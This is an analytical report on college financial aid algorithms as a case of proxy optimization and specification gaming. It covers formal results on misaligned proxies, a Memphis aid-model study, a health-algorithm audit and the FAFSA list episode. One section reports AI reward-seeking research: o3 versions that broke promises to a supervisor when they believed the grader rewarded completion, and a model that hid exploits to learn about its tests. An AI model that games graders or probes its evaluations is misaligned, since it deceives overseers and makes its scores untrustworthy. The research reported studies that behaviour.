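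If the Washington search had relied heavily on this flaw, fewer students should have enrolled than it predicted. The reported yield was slightly higher than predicted, but the lower count in the same dissertation suggests the opposite, so the question remains open. Even if the search did exploit the flaw, it would have wasted scholarship money rather than overridden an access goal.

Aid leveraging therefore counts as specification gaming only in the broad sense, and only at colleges that sincerely wanted access and did not knowingly sacrifice it for other goals. There is little public evidence of specification gaming in the narrower sense, in which an optimizer finds a loophole nobody expected.

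### Two formal results

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out mathematically when optimizing a proxy that leaves out some of the things people value should make things worse. They describe the world by *L* attributes, *s*₁ to *s*ₗ, and assume that people's utility *U*(*s*) rises with each one. A constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 limits what is possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the shared capacity. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *b*ᵢ. The optimizer receives a proxy that includes only *J* < *L* of the attributes.

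Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state *s*\*, every omitted attribute *k* ends up at its minimum:

*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ

If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute included in the proxy. This would improve its score, so it could not have finished optimizing.

A small example shows why this may look harmless at first. Suppose a college values revenue *R* and access *A* equally, so that *U* = *R* + *A*, and its resources limit it to *R*² + *A*² ≤ 100. It starts at *R* = 6 and *A* = 8, so *U* = 14. As the college raises revenue, *U* rises slightly to a peak of 14.1, when *R* and *A* are equal, then returns to 14 at *R* = 8 and *A* = 6. If the college keeps going until *R* = 10, *A* falls to zero and *U* falls to 10.

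Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can eventually fall below any level *u* if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* must be compact for every *u*). Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum.

Some of these assumptions fit financial aid. A pure revenue objective omits access, and when the aid budget is fixed, giving one student more leaves less for others. They fit less well at a college that has empty places and spends its extra revenue on need-based aid, because more revenue can increase access there.

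The assumption of complete optimization clearly fails, because consultants compare a limited number of schedules and administrators change the results. Access also cannot fall without limit, because the number of low-income students cannot go below zero, and public pledges or state rules may keep it well above that. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect pressure on access, but not a collapse.

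Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the problem by updating the proxy regularly, provided the optimizer does not change the world faster than they can react. Colleges usually revise their award policies once a year, which should give them time to react, but they have to check what happened to access before choosing the next objective.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different observation, which is that people choose proxies because they work under ordinary behavior. They call this ordinary behavior the base policy, π₀. A proxy reward *R̃* qualifies as reasonable if it has a positive correlation, *r* > 0, with the true reward *R* under the base policy. Let *J*(π, *R*) be the average true reward from following policy π. Reward hacking, their term for what goes wrong, occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse than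 the base policy on the true reward:

*J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π₀, *R*)

One of their tests uses a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. With typical human driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone behind the blocking cars waited. Measured by total commute time, the result was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving.

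Enrollment is a plausible proxy of this kind for access. If 30 percent of a college's students come from low-income families and the mix stays the same, 100 additional students will include about 30 low-income ones. This correlation can break down once the college tries to raise enrollment by recruiting affluent students from other states. In the earlier example of a university that added mostly affluent nonresidents, the number of low-income students rose while their share fell. The policy counts as reward hacking if the goal is to raise that share, but not if the goal is to enroll more low-income students, since the university did so.

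Revenue is a less convincing proxy for access. Low-income students usually pay less, so revenue and access tend to be negatively correlated across students. The two might rise together from year to year if a college spends more on need-based aid as it gets richer, but there seems to be no public estimate of this correlation. If it was never positive, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result reward hacking, because revenue would never have been a reasonable proxy for access.

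They also prove a lower bound on how much the true reward changes:

gain in *R* ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in *R̃* − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new behavior departs from the old. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward could rise but might fall by as much as one standard deviation. The same proxy improvement is therefore less reassuring when it comes from a bigger change in behavior.

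The natural base policy for a college is the need-based system that came before aid leveraging. But the bound applies only if the new policy sticks to actions that the base policy sometimes took. A college that gave grants only to students with need never offered $20,000 to a wealthy one, so the bound doesn't cover such offers. The choice of base policy also affects whether a case counts as specification gaming. The University of Washington's search replaced schedules that consultants had already optimized, and it could look harmless compared with those schedules even if both were worse for access than need-based aid.

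*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and notes that it is less strict than an earlier one by Skalse and others, under which a proxy is safe only if it is the true reward on a different scale. By that earlier standard, almost any number a college could optimize would be hackable, so the label would be less useful for telling good aid policies from bad ones.

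### How this compares with reward hacking in AI models

An aid optimizer, like an AI model, can achieve a high score without producing the intended result. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the objective becomes more serious as algorithms improve. A college therefore has more reason to check its objective when it moves from comparing a few schedules by hand to searching thousands.

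Recent AI models can work out how someone will grade them, which aid optimizers apparently cannot do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score from an automated grader, and did not include safety training.

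The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model acts on what it has learned about its grader's criteria, the two copies should behave differently.

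In the late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model had become much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader during training. It was important to set the grader's preference against that of the company's leaders, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might have assumed that everyone else shared it.

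An enrollment model contains only weights for inputs such as grades and aid, so it has no comparable beliefs to change. If a university president started to care more about low-income students, the search for an aid schedule would return the same kind of result until someone changed the score. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can get high rewards without representing the reward process, and they do not count such a model as reward-seeking. On the public evidence, aid optimizers and the CoastRunners boat are both models of this kind.

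They also cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing group, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. No public account describes an aid optimizer doing anything similar, such as altering the enrollment records that a college uses to judge the optimizer's performance. The people who work with an aid model do know who judges them. An enrollment manager whose job depends on net tuition revenue has good reason to focus on it, and so does a consultant whose contract is up for renewal.

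Aid optimization also gives people more time to step in than reinforcement learning, where a run can update a model many times before anyone reviews its behavior. The Washington search scored fewer than 20,000 schedules in simulation, then administrators adjusted the result and waited months to see who enrolled. But slow feedback can also hide harm, because a college learns within months whether its new awards raised enrollment but may need six years to learn whether those students graduated.

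Finally, calling an award schedule specification gaming requires deciding whose intentions count. Højmark and colleagues knew what each party in their experiment wanted because they had written the documents themselves. A college has trustees, a president, an aid director and often a state legislature, who may disagree about what a scholarship is for. The finance office may therefore consider a schedule a success even if the aid director considers it a failure.

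## How the gap between goal and outcome was found

Colleges judged their aid policies mainly by yield and net tuition revenue, and both can improve while a college loses low-income students. People outside the colleges therefore uncovered most of what the public knows about the effect on access, often decades after the practice began.

### Why colleges' own numbers gave no warning

Suppose a private college charges $40,000 in tuition and admits 1,000 applicants a year. In the second year, it stops offering large awards to some of its low-income applicants and gives small discounts to wealthier ones. The low-income students who enroll pay $8,000 in tuition in both years. The other students pay $24,000 in the first year and $23,000 in the second.

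| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Students enrolled | 250 | 270 |
| Yield | 25% | 27% |
| Net tuition revenue | $4.8 million | $5.5 million |
| Discount rate | 52% | 49% |
| Low-income students enrolled | 75 | 50 |

The enrollment office can report that yield, revenue and the discount rate improved, even though the college has lost a third of its low-income students. The average price for low-income students hasn't changed, since it covers only those who enrolled.

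The forecast could have been accurate. If a model predicts that low-income students will turn down small awards, and they do, there is no forecasting error that might prompt someone to look more closely.

Colleges could have taken a warning from the share of their students with Pell Grants, but that figure does not show what those students pay. For a long time, outsiders had little other information, according to Burd's May 2013 New America post, *A Better Way to Measure a College's Commitment to Serving Low-Income Students*. At the University of Cincinnati, 27 percent of students received Pell Grants, which repeatedly earned it a top spot in rankings of wealthy colleges by low-income enrollment. Its lowest-income students still paid an average of nearly $15,000 after grants. Syracuse University had the same Pell share, and its neediest students paid over $18,000.

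### What outsiders could learn, and when

Merit aid was already common by about 1980. The table shows how much later the main outside evidence appeared.

| Channel | What it showed | Period covered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal net price data | What low-income students paid at each college | 2010-11 | 2013 |
| Colleges' spending on merit aid | What 339 public universities gave students without need | 2001 to 2017 | 2020 |
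| Insiders' book | How college leaders and consultants set goals | 1970s onward | 2024 |
| Newspaper investigation | Discounts at particular colleges, and vendors' sales talk | Recent years | 2025 |
| National student survey | Who received merit aid, by family income | 2019-20 | 2026 |

Academic researchers noticed part of the pattern earlier, in the 2006 study of National Merit scholarships, but it covered only 100 colleges.

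In 2008, Congress made a broader check possible by requiring colleges to report net prices by family income for students with federal aid. Burd used these figures in the first *Undermining Pell* report, published in May 2013, and found that nearly two-thirds of the private colleges charged students from families earning $30,000 or less a net price above $15,000.

Burd judged each college by two numbers, its Pell share and the net price for its lowest-income students. A college could do well on one and badly on the other, as Cincinnati did. In the 2018 report, Burd found 48 public four-year colleges that did well on both, with more than half their students receiving Pell grants and a net price under $10,000.

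Burd repeated the analysis three times and found that the share of public colleges charging their lowest-income students more than $10,000 rose from 34 percent in the first report to 39 percent in 2011-12, 47 percent in 2013-14, and 52 percent in the fourth report. Education Week (2014) gave the 2011-12 figure as 45 percent when the second report came out, so the early part of the rise is uncertain. At private colleges, the share stayed at 94 to 95 percent from the second report on, and Burd left them out of the fourth because so little had changed.

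The net price data cover affluent students much less well than poor ones. New America cites a 2011 report in which 82 percent of full-time students with family incomes of $30,000 or less received federal grants or loans, compared with about a third of those with incomes over $110,000. The data leave out affluent students who receive only merit aid from their college. A 2008 House proposal would have required colleges to report their average grants and net prices for all students by income. College lobbyists opposed it, arguing that colleges cannot know the incomes of families who don't apply for federal aid. Burd replied that colleges could at least report on everyone who received a grant from them.

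Without those figures, the net price data cannot show whether a college charges poor students so much because it was short of money or because it spent the money on richer students.

The federal student survey that NACAC analyzed fills part of this gap because it includes affluent students with merit awards. Its use as a warning is limited because NACAC published its analysis about six years after the students received the awards, and a national sample cannot show what one college did. Burd's 2020 study of merit aid covered individual universities, but by then some of the spending was almost two decades old.

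Journalists and insiders could explain motives, which none of these datasets record. Lieber's *New York Times* investigation in May 2025 examined the College of Charleston and EAB. *Lifting the Veil on Enrollment Management*, published a year earlier, brought together journalists, researchers, former college leaders and former enrollment managers. New America called it the first book to treat enrollment management as an industry. These accounts depend on who is willing to talk, and several of the best-known insiders spoke after leaving the job. They can show that an aid office faced pressure over revenue, but not how many students lost aid as a result.

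### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Investigators with legal powers can demand documents that a reporter or researcher cannot. But so far, official inquiries into college pricing have mostly been about whether competitors coordinated their prices in violation of antitrust law.

One of these inquiries may have made it harder for colleges to correct the problem. In 2013 the Justice Department investigated discussions among college presidents about how to stop giving so much merit aid to students who did not need it. The department dropped the inquiry later that year, but according to the article reposted by the House Judiciary Committee, the investigation scared many leaders away from discussing the matter.

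On April 8, 2025, Republican leaders of congressional committees wrote to the eight Ivy League universities about possible collusion. The House Judiciary Committee argued that the widespread use of enrollment software and nonpublic algorithms gave colleges "the ability to engage in algorithmic collusion." In June the committee subpoenaed Harvard, and its chairman accused the university of withholding material on how it set tuition and awarded aid, according to Harvard Magazine's *House Judiciary Committee Subpoenas Harvard Over Tuition Costs* (2025).

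At a House hearing in September, another lawmaker, Owens (2025), said that colleges used algorithms to set discounts "often based not on merit or need" but on how likely a student was to enroll.

On October 1, the leaders of the House and Senate judiciary committees wrote to EAB, RNL, the College Board and two software companies, Oracle and Ellucian. Grassley and colleagues gave EAB two weeks to describe each product it sold to undergraduate colleges. They asked for the purpose of each algorithm, who created it, what data it was trained on and which colleges used it. Their legal theory was that competing colleges might be coordinating prices if the same software used each college's confidential data to make recommendations to the others.

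Lawyers interviewed about the letters wanted to know whether the firms pooled data from competing clients, and whether they did so in real time during the application season. Answers would help establish collusion but show little about access, because a college that sets its awards alone can still drop every low-income applicant.

Private lawsuits have a similar limit. *Payments Go Out in Financial Aid Price-Fixing Suit* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2026) reports that in August 2026 students and alumni began receiving payments from a suit alleging that Cornell and 16 other institutions conspired to fix tuition and aid. Cornell had not settled. The same month, a Massachusetts judge allowed a suit to proceed against Dartmouth and other elite colleges over early decision, under which applicants commit to attend if admitted. The plaintiffs allege that the colleges used the practice to inflate tuition,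 as The EDU Ledger (2026) reported in *Early Decision Antitrust Case Against Dartmouth and Other COFHE Members Moves Forward*.

*Lowering College Costs Requires More Federal Investment, Not Less*, congressional testimony published by The Century Foundation, argues that antitrust enforcement can change parts of the pricing system, but that colleges far beyond the Ivy League set high prices and use discounts to maximize revenue and yield. It warns that if the government also cut federal support, low- and middle-income families could end up with less access.

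### The college list on the federal aid form

In one case, outsiders exposed a practice and the government ended it within about two years. Students who filled out the FAFSA online could name up to ten colleges to receive their information. The Education Department sent each college the whole list, in the order the student had entered it.

The FAFSA did not ask students to rank the colleges, but most did. According to Money's *Before You List Colleges on Your FAFSA, Read This*, admitted students enrolled at the college they listed first about half to two-thirds of the time. The figure was about a third for the second college and 10 percent for the third.

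A college that follows the revenue rule could save a lot of money with this information. Assuming the tuition, cost and response to aid from the first worked example, and that list position gives a student's chance of enrolling without aid, a student who lists the college first, with a 60 percent chance, would get nothing under the rule. A student who lists it second would get about $5,400, and one who lists it third about $10,700. The real figures would differ, because Money's percentages describe students who had already seen their aid offers. Still, an applicant could lose thousands of dollars by honestly listing a favorite college first on a form meant to help families pay.

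Inside Higher Ed reported in October 2013 that some colleges were using the order in which students listed schools on the FAFSA. The College Solution's *A Dirty Little FAFSA Secret*, a blog post from the same week, said that a college might reject or wait-list students who had listed it near the bottom, and might also reduce aid based on the order. Nobody knew how many colleges did either. Students were not told that colleges could see the list, according to Higher Ed Dive, and the U.S. Department of Education promised to review the practice.

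The enrollment management firm Ruffalo Noel Levitz defended colleges' use of FAFSA data in *Using FAFSA data ethically and strategically for enrollment management* (2014), complaining of "sensationalized headlines" implying that colleges were misusing "this very important data" against students.

Evidence of harm was weaker than the headlines suggested. AACRAO's *Modest Use of FAFSA List* (2015) noted that list order corresponded strongly with students' preferences, but described reports of colleges using it in decisions as anecdotal. A study released that year suggested that some moderately selective colleges had reduced aid based on list order. But the published version, Porter and Conzelmann's *Strategic use of FAFSA list information by colleges* (2017), found little evidence that list position affected aid packages in a 2011-12 federal survey. Either few colleges reduced aid this way,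 or the effect was too small or too concentrated to detect in a national sample.

The department acted before the question was settled. In CBS News' *Feds to stop tipping off colleges on student choices*, a department official said that some colleges used the list to decide whether to offer aid, and summarized their reasoning as "why spend money if the student would likely come to my school anyway?" The department also concluded that colleges had no legitimate need for the list when awarding aid.

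On November 12, 2015, *Listing of Colleges on ISIRs* (Baker, 2015) announced that, starting with the 2016-17 form, each college would see only its own code, with the other colleges' fields left blank. Students would still receive a report with their full list, but Baker barred colleges from requiring students to hand it over.

The change took effect on January 1, 2016, a little over two years after the first news report. State grant agencies could still see the list, and some states required students to put a state university first to qualify for certain grants. AACRAO's *More Changes to FAFSA List* (2016) reported that the department planned to restrict the agencies' access too, over the objections of some state officials.

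The department could act quickly because it controlled the data and did not have to inspect a college's model or prove that any student had lost money. But it removed only one input. A college that wanted to offer keen students less aid could still judge keenness from campus visits and opened emails, and it had the same financial reason to do so.

### An audit of a health-care algorithm

Outsiders have never had access to a college's aid model, its objective and its results together. Researchers had all three for a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm ranked patients by their predicted medical costs, although its stated goal was to identify those with complex health needs.

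The program gave patients with serious conditions more attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Each patient received a risk score. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, the researchers had the score, the insurance records behind it, later costs, and medical records showing how sick the patient was. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same scores.

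Checking the algorithm only against costs would have missed the gap. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995, so the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it learned to treat lower spending as better health.

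In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the illnesses patients had that year, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested a more practical repair. They trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent:

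| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

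Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled in the program. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health, 26.9 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, gives a likely reason for such failures: clinicians see patients one at a time and cannot judge a model across a whole population. An aid officer who adjusts individual offers has much the same problem.

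When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. That reduction comes from a test and does not show that patients' care changed. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to build on the work in a later version.

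Researchers have since used the case to study proxy labels more generally. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies when its label is flawed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that could identify the least biased of the three labels using data from 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data. An auditor may therefore need fewer records than the original study had, but someone still has to supply the alternative labels.

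A 2024 federal rule prohibits discrimination through patient care decision tools, including algorithms that assess risk. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that the rule requires health-care organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify the risk of discrimination from these tools. A federal court struck down other parts of the rule in October 2025, in a decision that HHS (2026) describes as concerning gender identity and the definition of sex discrimination.

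### What an audit of an aid model would need

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem because they had a measure of health that did not depend on cost, could compare it by race, and had no stake in the algorithm. The manufacturer had enough data to confirm the bias once someone asked, so it could probably have found the bias earlier. Many colleges are in a similar position, since they have data on the family incomes, awards and enrollment decisions of everyone who applied for aid.

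Burd also had an independent measure of the goal from a federal database, broken down by income. But Burd had no access to the models, so the *Undermining Pell* reports could show that low-income students faced high prices but not why. In the aid-form case, by contrast, reporters and officials knew about a specific mechanism but had little evidence of how many students it had hurt.

An audit that could do both would need each admitted student's family income, predicted chance of enrolling at different award levels, actual award and unmet need, along with the objective and constraints that produced the awards. Auditors could then rerun the model with a different objective and see which students' offers changed, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did with different labels. They would also need records from outside the college to learn whether students who turned it down enrolled elsewhere or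 gave up on a degree.

Outsiders cannot currently check an individual vendor's model for this gap. Brookings reported in 2021 that the data needed to confirm the suspected harms were not public, and commercial firms have little reason to reveal how their products work. Proposed disclosure rules would give outsiders some of this information. The congressional letters of October 2025 did not ask how the algorithms affected students at different income levels, so even if the firms answered every question, lawmakers would learn what the models were for but not who had lost aid because of them.

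## Writing access goals into the optimizer

A college can write access into an aid model in two ways. It can add access to the score, for example by counting each enrolled low-income student as worth extra dollars. Or it can leave the score unchanged and add a constraint, such as a minimum expected number or share of low-income students. Brookings notes that a college can turn anything it can quantify for every applicant into a constraint. The harder problems are choosing the right quantity and deciding how much revenue to give up for it.

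### A bonus or a minimum

The low-income student in the earlier worked example brings in $5,000, costs $6,000 to educate, and has a 60 percent chance of enrolling with a $25,000 award. Suppose the college adds a bonus of *λ* dollars to the score for each low-income student who enrolls. Nobody pays this bonus; it only changes how the program ranks award schedules. The offer to this student is now worth

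0.60 × (*λ* − $1,000)

This is positive whenever *λ* is above $1,000. If the college has enough aid money for everyone, any bonus above that amount gets the student an offer.

When aid money is scarce, the offer must also add at least as much surplus per dollar as other uses of the money. The five affluent awards add $2,000 of surplus for $10,000 of expected aid, or 20 cents per dollar. The low-income student's award has an expected cost of $15,000, so it must add $3,000 to match that rate. Solving 0.60 × (*λ* − $1,000) = $3,000 gives a bonus *λ* of $6,000.

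This calculation assumes that the college limits the aid it expects to spend. If it instead limits the aid it offers to $25,000, as in the original example, the single large award only has to match the $2,000 from the five small ones, and a bonus of about $4,300 is enough.

A constraint leads to the same price. Suppose a larger college expects to spend $300,000 on aid and has plenty of applicants like these. The table shows its best schedule for three different minimums:

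| Minimum expected low-income students | Low-income students offered $25,000 | Affluent students offered $5,000 | Change in expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 150 | +$60,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 75 | +$24,000 |
| 12 | 20 | 0 | −$12,000 |

Each low-income student who enrolls uses $25,000 of aid that would have earned the college $5,000 if spent on affluent students. The college also loses $1,000 on the student directly. Raising the minimum by one student therefore costs $6,000, which is the constraint's shadow price.

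The match with the bonus is not a coincidence. Let *S*(*x*) be the expected surplus from award schedule *x*, *N*(*x*) the expected number of low-income students, and *m* the minimum. The standard way to maximize *S* subject to *N* ≥ *m* is to maximize

*S*(*x*) + *λ* × (*N*(*x*) − *m*)

Since *m* is fixed, the best schedule maximizes *S* + *λN*, the original score plus a bonus of *λ* per low-income student. The correct *λ* is the shadow price. If the college would have enrolled more than *m* low-income students anyway, the constraint does not bind, and *λ* is zero.

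A minimum share, unlike a minimum number, also penalizes enrolling other students. Requiring 30 percent of the class to be low-income means that 0.7 times the number of low-income students must be at least 0.3 times the number of other students. When this constraint binds, it adds a bonus of 0.7*λ* for each low-income student and subtracts 0.3*λ* for each other student. A college with 60 low-income students in a class of 250 could reach 30 percent by enrolling about 21 more low-income students or 50 fewer other students. The second method adds no low-income students, so a minimum number is safer if the goal is to enroll more of them.

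Bonuses and constraints are not always interchangeable in practice. In the table, a bonus of $5,900 produces the top row and a bonus of $6,100 produces the bottom row. Only a constraint reliably produces the middle row. Real applicants differ more than those in the table, so a bonus would usually give a less extreme result, but a small change in the bonus could still shift a lot of money.

If affluent students become more profitable, a college that uses a fixed bonus for low-income students will enroll fewer of them. A college that sets a minimum will keep the same predicted number but give up more revenue to do so, and it may not notice unless someone reports the shadow price.

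The shadow price is itself an estimate. If a $5,000 award raises an affluent student's chance of enrolling to 37 percent instead of 40, each of these awards loses $170, and the college should not make them. Aid money is then no longer scarce, and the price of enrolling a low-income student falls from $6,000 to $1,000. A college may therefore think access is too expensive because it overestimates what its merit aid earns.

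### The University of Memphis study

Phan and colleagues ran the fullest public test of an aid model that includes students' interests in its objective. The University of Memphis already awarded aid by fixed rules, so two students with the same residency and academic record got the same merit offer. Its financial aid office suspected the rules could be better and asked the team for a schedule that would improve enrollment, revenue, academic profile, access and affordability. The office recognized that these goals might conflict.

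The data covered 7,564 US applicants who had filed a FAFSA and whom the university had admitted as freshmen for fall 2020. They made up about two-thirds of the admitted US freshmen, and 2,340 of them enrolled. The team built 94 inputs and compared several classifiers. Gradient boosting, which the University of Washington researchers also chose, performed best. It scored 0.96 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.85 for the Washington model. The team tested the model on applicants from the same year as the training data, so the score does not show how well the model would predict a later class.

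An aid schedule in this study sets one award for each group of students with similar academic records and another for each group with similar need. In the team's example, a student with an academic score of 0.4 and $15,000 of need gets $2,000 for merit and $2,500 for need.

The search starts from an approximation of the university's existing schedule and slightly raises or lowers one award. The classifier then predicts who would enroll, and the program calculates the new score. It keeps any change that improves the score. To avoid getting stuck on a mediocre schedule, it also accepts some changes that worsen the score, but fewer as the search continues.

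The full objective is a weighted sum of six predicted outcomes:

α₁ × enrollment + α₂ × net revenue − α₃ × average unmet need + α₄ × accessibility + α₅ × return on aid + α₆ × academic achievement

Users choose the weights α₁ to α₆, and a weight of zero removes an outcome from the score. Administrators also set constraints. The schedule could have at most six merit awards and four need-based ones, each within a set range. The largest merit award could be four times the largest need-based award, so the rules limited how much the optimizer could help a student with great need and average grades before the search began.

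The table compares schedules from different objectives with the university's actual results. The last row describes one of seven schedules that the team singled out as affordable for the university:

| What the search optimized | Enrollment | Net revenue | Aid budget | Average unmet need | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | +32% | +29% | +48% | +$3,320 | +189% |
| Enrollment and unmet need | +17% | −26% | +191% | −$403 | +132% |
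| Enrollment, unmet need and revenue | +8.3% | +6.9% | +16% | +$825 | +124% |
| The same three, with a modest budget change | +1.3% | +0.1% | +6.5% | +$3 | +105% |

Optimizing for enrollment alone gives excellent results on the two numbers colleges usually watch, but it leaves the average student with a much larger funding gap. Adding unmet need to the score closes that gap but reduces the university's revenue by a quarter. Adding revenue as well produces a compromise.

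The choice of objective mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When the team optimized enrollment, the predicted gain was 31.4 percent with a simpler search that never accepts a worse schedule and 31.9 to 32.3 percent with the more elaborate one.

The schedule in the last row cut merit aid by 2.2 percent and raised need-based aid by 93.4 percent. For the total to rise by only 6.5 percent, need-based aid must have started at about 9 percent of the university's aid budget, so the university could nearly double it at little cost. All seven schedules cut merit aid, by 2 to 18 percent, and raised need-based aid, by 93 to 227 percent. A college that already spent half its aid budget on need-based aid could not expect to nearly double it so cheaply.

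The seven affordable schedules raised predicted enrollment by 1.3 to 3.6 percent, which is smaller than the errors in Klauth's forecasts for 2024. Tzanoulinou and colleagues' summary of the study could lead readers to overstate this effect, because it reports a rise of about 32 percent in expected enrollment alongside seven affordable schedules that more than doubled accessibility. The 32 percent rise came from optimizing enrollment alone, with 48 percent more aid.

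There is no public evidence that the university adopted any of the schedules. It had good reason to consider them, since its own financial aid office had requested the work and one of the researchers directed its institutional research office. The University of Memphis announcement *Prof. Phan Receives Best Paper Award at EDM 2022* (2022) quotes conference organizers praising the work's "impressive practical impact" but does not mention any use of it. The university has an access program, Access Memphis, but University of Memphis (2019) announced it more than a year before the students in the data enrolled. Phan and colleagues say that universities should adjust the schedules before using them, and they withheld the actual award amounts because of the university's concerns.

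### What the accessibility measure counts

In the most striking result, accessibility doubled while revenue stayed flat. Phan and colleagues define accessibility as the expected number of enrolled students who were offered merit or need-based aid by the university and whose unmet need exceeds a threshold the university chose. They define unmet need as the cost of attendance minus the expected family contribution, the Pell Grant and the university's own awards.

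The criticism that follows is an analysis of this published definition, and Phan and colleagues do not make it themselves. Suppose the threshold is $5,000, and a student needs $12,000 after the family contribution and the Pell Grant:

| Award | Unmet need | Chance of enrolling | Added to accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | 20% | 0 |
| $100 | $11,900 | 20% | 0.20 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | 35% | 0.35 |
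| $12,000 | $0 | 60% | 0 |

A token award of $100 raises the measure even though it changes nothing for the student. Meeting the student's full need triples the chance of enrolling, yet it adds nothing to the measure. The team may have meant to use need before the university's own awards, since it describes the threshold as a level of need that state and federal programs cannot cover. That definition would fix the bottom row, but the $100 award would still raise the measure.

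The results suggest this problem matters. The schedule that raised accessibility by 105 percent increased enrollment by only 1.3 percent, or about 30 students, and barely changed average unmet need. Part of the accessibility gain could come from low-income students replacing affluent ones, but it could also come from small awards to students who would otherwise have enrolled with large unmet need and no award. Some schedules that cut the total aid budget by 20 to 30 percent still raised accessibility by around 110 percent. Because accessibility roughly doubled whether the university spent more or much less, it probably depends mainly on how many students get any award at all.

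The reported schedules came from optimizing enrollment, unmet need and revenue, so the search did not exploit this weakness. The team calculated accessibility only afterwards. If a college included accessibility in the score with a large weight, a search could raise it by spreading very small awards among students with large gaps. That would be specification gaming in the narrower sense, because the search would be exploiting an objective written specifically to promote access.

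Average unmet need is also a flawed measure because it rises when a college enrolls more students with large gaps, even if no student's own gap grows. The $3,320 increase from optimizing enrollment could in principle have come entirely from the additional students, if their gaps averaged about $13,700 more than everyone else's. Putting a heavy weight on reducing the average therefore partly rewards enrolling fewer poor students. In the published formula, a student whose family could pay more than the full cost has negative unmet need, which offsets another student's gap.

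Two better measures would be the number of low-income students who enroll and the number of those students who could realistically pay what aid doesn't cover. A token award would improve either measure only if it led a student to enroll or made the remaining cost affordable.

### The most important input

Phan and colleagues found that the input "other financing sources" had an importance of 0.712 in the classifier, far above any other input. They say this financing typically consists of loans and conclude that students depend heavily on borrowing to attend.

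Another possible explanation is that the input records loans that students took after deciding to enroll. This too is an inference from the published description, not a finding of the study. According to the University of Memphis' *Financial Aid* page, the university currently offers loans, which students then accept or decline. An admitted student who has chosen another college has no reason to accept a loan at Memphis. If the data contain accepted loans, this input nearly records the outcome, much like the mark in Klauth's model for students who were no longer interested.

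The study's description of its data doesn't settle whether this problem exists. It lists "all other aid offers before loans" among the financial inputs, which would mean state grants and outside scholarships. If the input does contain those, and the offers date from before students decided, there is no problem.

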